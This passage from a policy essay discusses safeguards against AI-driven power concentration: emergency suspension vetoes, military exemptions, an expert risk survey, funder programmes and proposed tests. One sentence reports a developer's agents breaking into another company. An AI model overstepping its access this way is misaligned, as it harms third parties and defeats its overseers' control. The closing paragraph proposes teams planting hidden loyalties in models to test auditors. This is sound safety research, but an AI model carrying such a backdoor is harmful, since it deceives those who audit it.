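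**Emergencies** require different rules for stopping and starting. For example, any one body could be allowed to suspend a training run for three days, with a majority needed to extend the suspension. This would allow a quick response if a developer's agents broke into another company, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. The power to suspend would not help if the safest response were to act, such as by giving hospitals a restricted model to defend themselves against an attack. An emergency exemption would save time, but it would also give a leader who wanted to seize power a strong reason to declare an emergency.

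Vetoes in one country also leave foreign developers free to continue. In *The New AI Policy Frontier*, Leicht warns that governments dislike giving up control of a technology they already consider important, and that security officials will ask whether a more centralised rival would win. He suggests separating civilian from military uses of AI, but suspects the same abilities will be valuable for both. A government might accept vetoes over commercial models but exempt the military, where a seizure of power would be most dangerous.

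### How researchers and funders rank the safeguards

Researchers have ranked the risks more carefully than the remedies. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who placed both competitive dynamics and the centralisation of power among the five most severe of 24 risks. On average, the experts saw more than a 10% chance that centralisation would have catastrophic effects by 2030, even if governments and companies took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. But the survey defined catastrophe broadly, including $100 billion of damage as well as the collapse of democratic norms. It also counted an unfair distribution of AI's benefits as part of centralisation, so the figure is not an estimate of the risk of a coup.

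Hadshar leans towards measures that would help against several threats, such as stronger checks and balances or AI tools that help people understand what is happening, but she is unsure how to rank them. In *New 80k problem profile*, she describes her overview as an interim attempt, not a consensus view, and notes that many measures address only one way power might become concentrated.

Funders have mostly backed several approaches at once. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed in July 2026, listed twelve areas in no order of priority. They included AI that refuses illegal orders, oversight of governments' use of AI, and computing capacity in more democracies. Typical grants would be $100,000 to $2 million a year. Longview also asked for ideas on how to regulate AI without concentrating power, which suggests it does not consider the problem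 solved.

The Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* offered up to $4 million and funded thirteen projects, from investigative journalism to hard-to-remove safeguards for open models. The institute considers open models insufficient to put power in the public's hands, and said it would probably reject proposals that equated wide availability with democracy.

Almost nobody has tested these safeguards. 80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen people working on AI-driven concentration of power and writes, "We don't know yet what works". It advises most people to keep the problem in mind instead of working on it directly, partly because badly executed plans could backfire. No frontier developer has ever needed the consent of several independent public bodies to train a model, so there is no evidence of how often those bodies would disagree, how long they would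 take or whether they would notice a dangerous project.

Some tests would be fairly cheap. Davidson and his co-authors want specialist teams to try to plant hidden loyalties in models, which would show how many the auditors missed. A government could also simulate an emergency with five veto-holders and measure how long they took to agree. Neither exercise would show how the participants would behave if a president or chief executive threatened to dismiss them.
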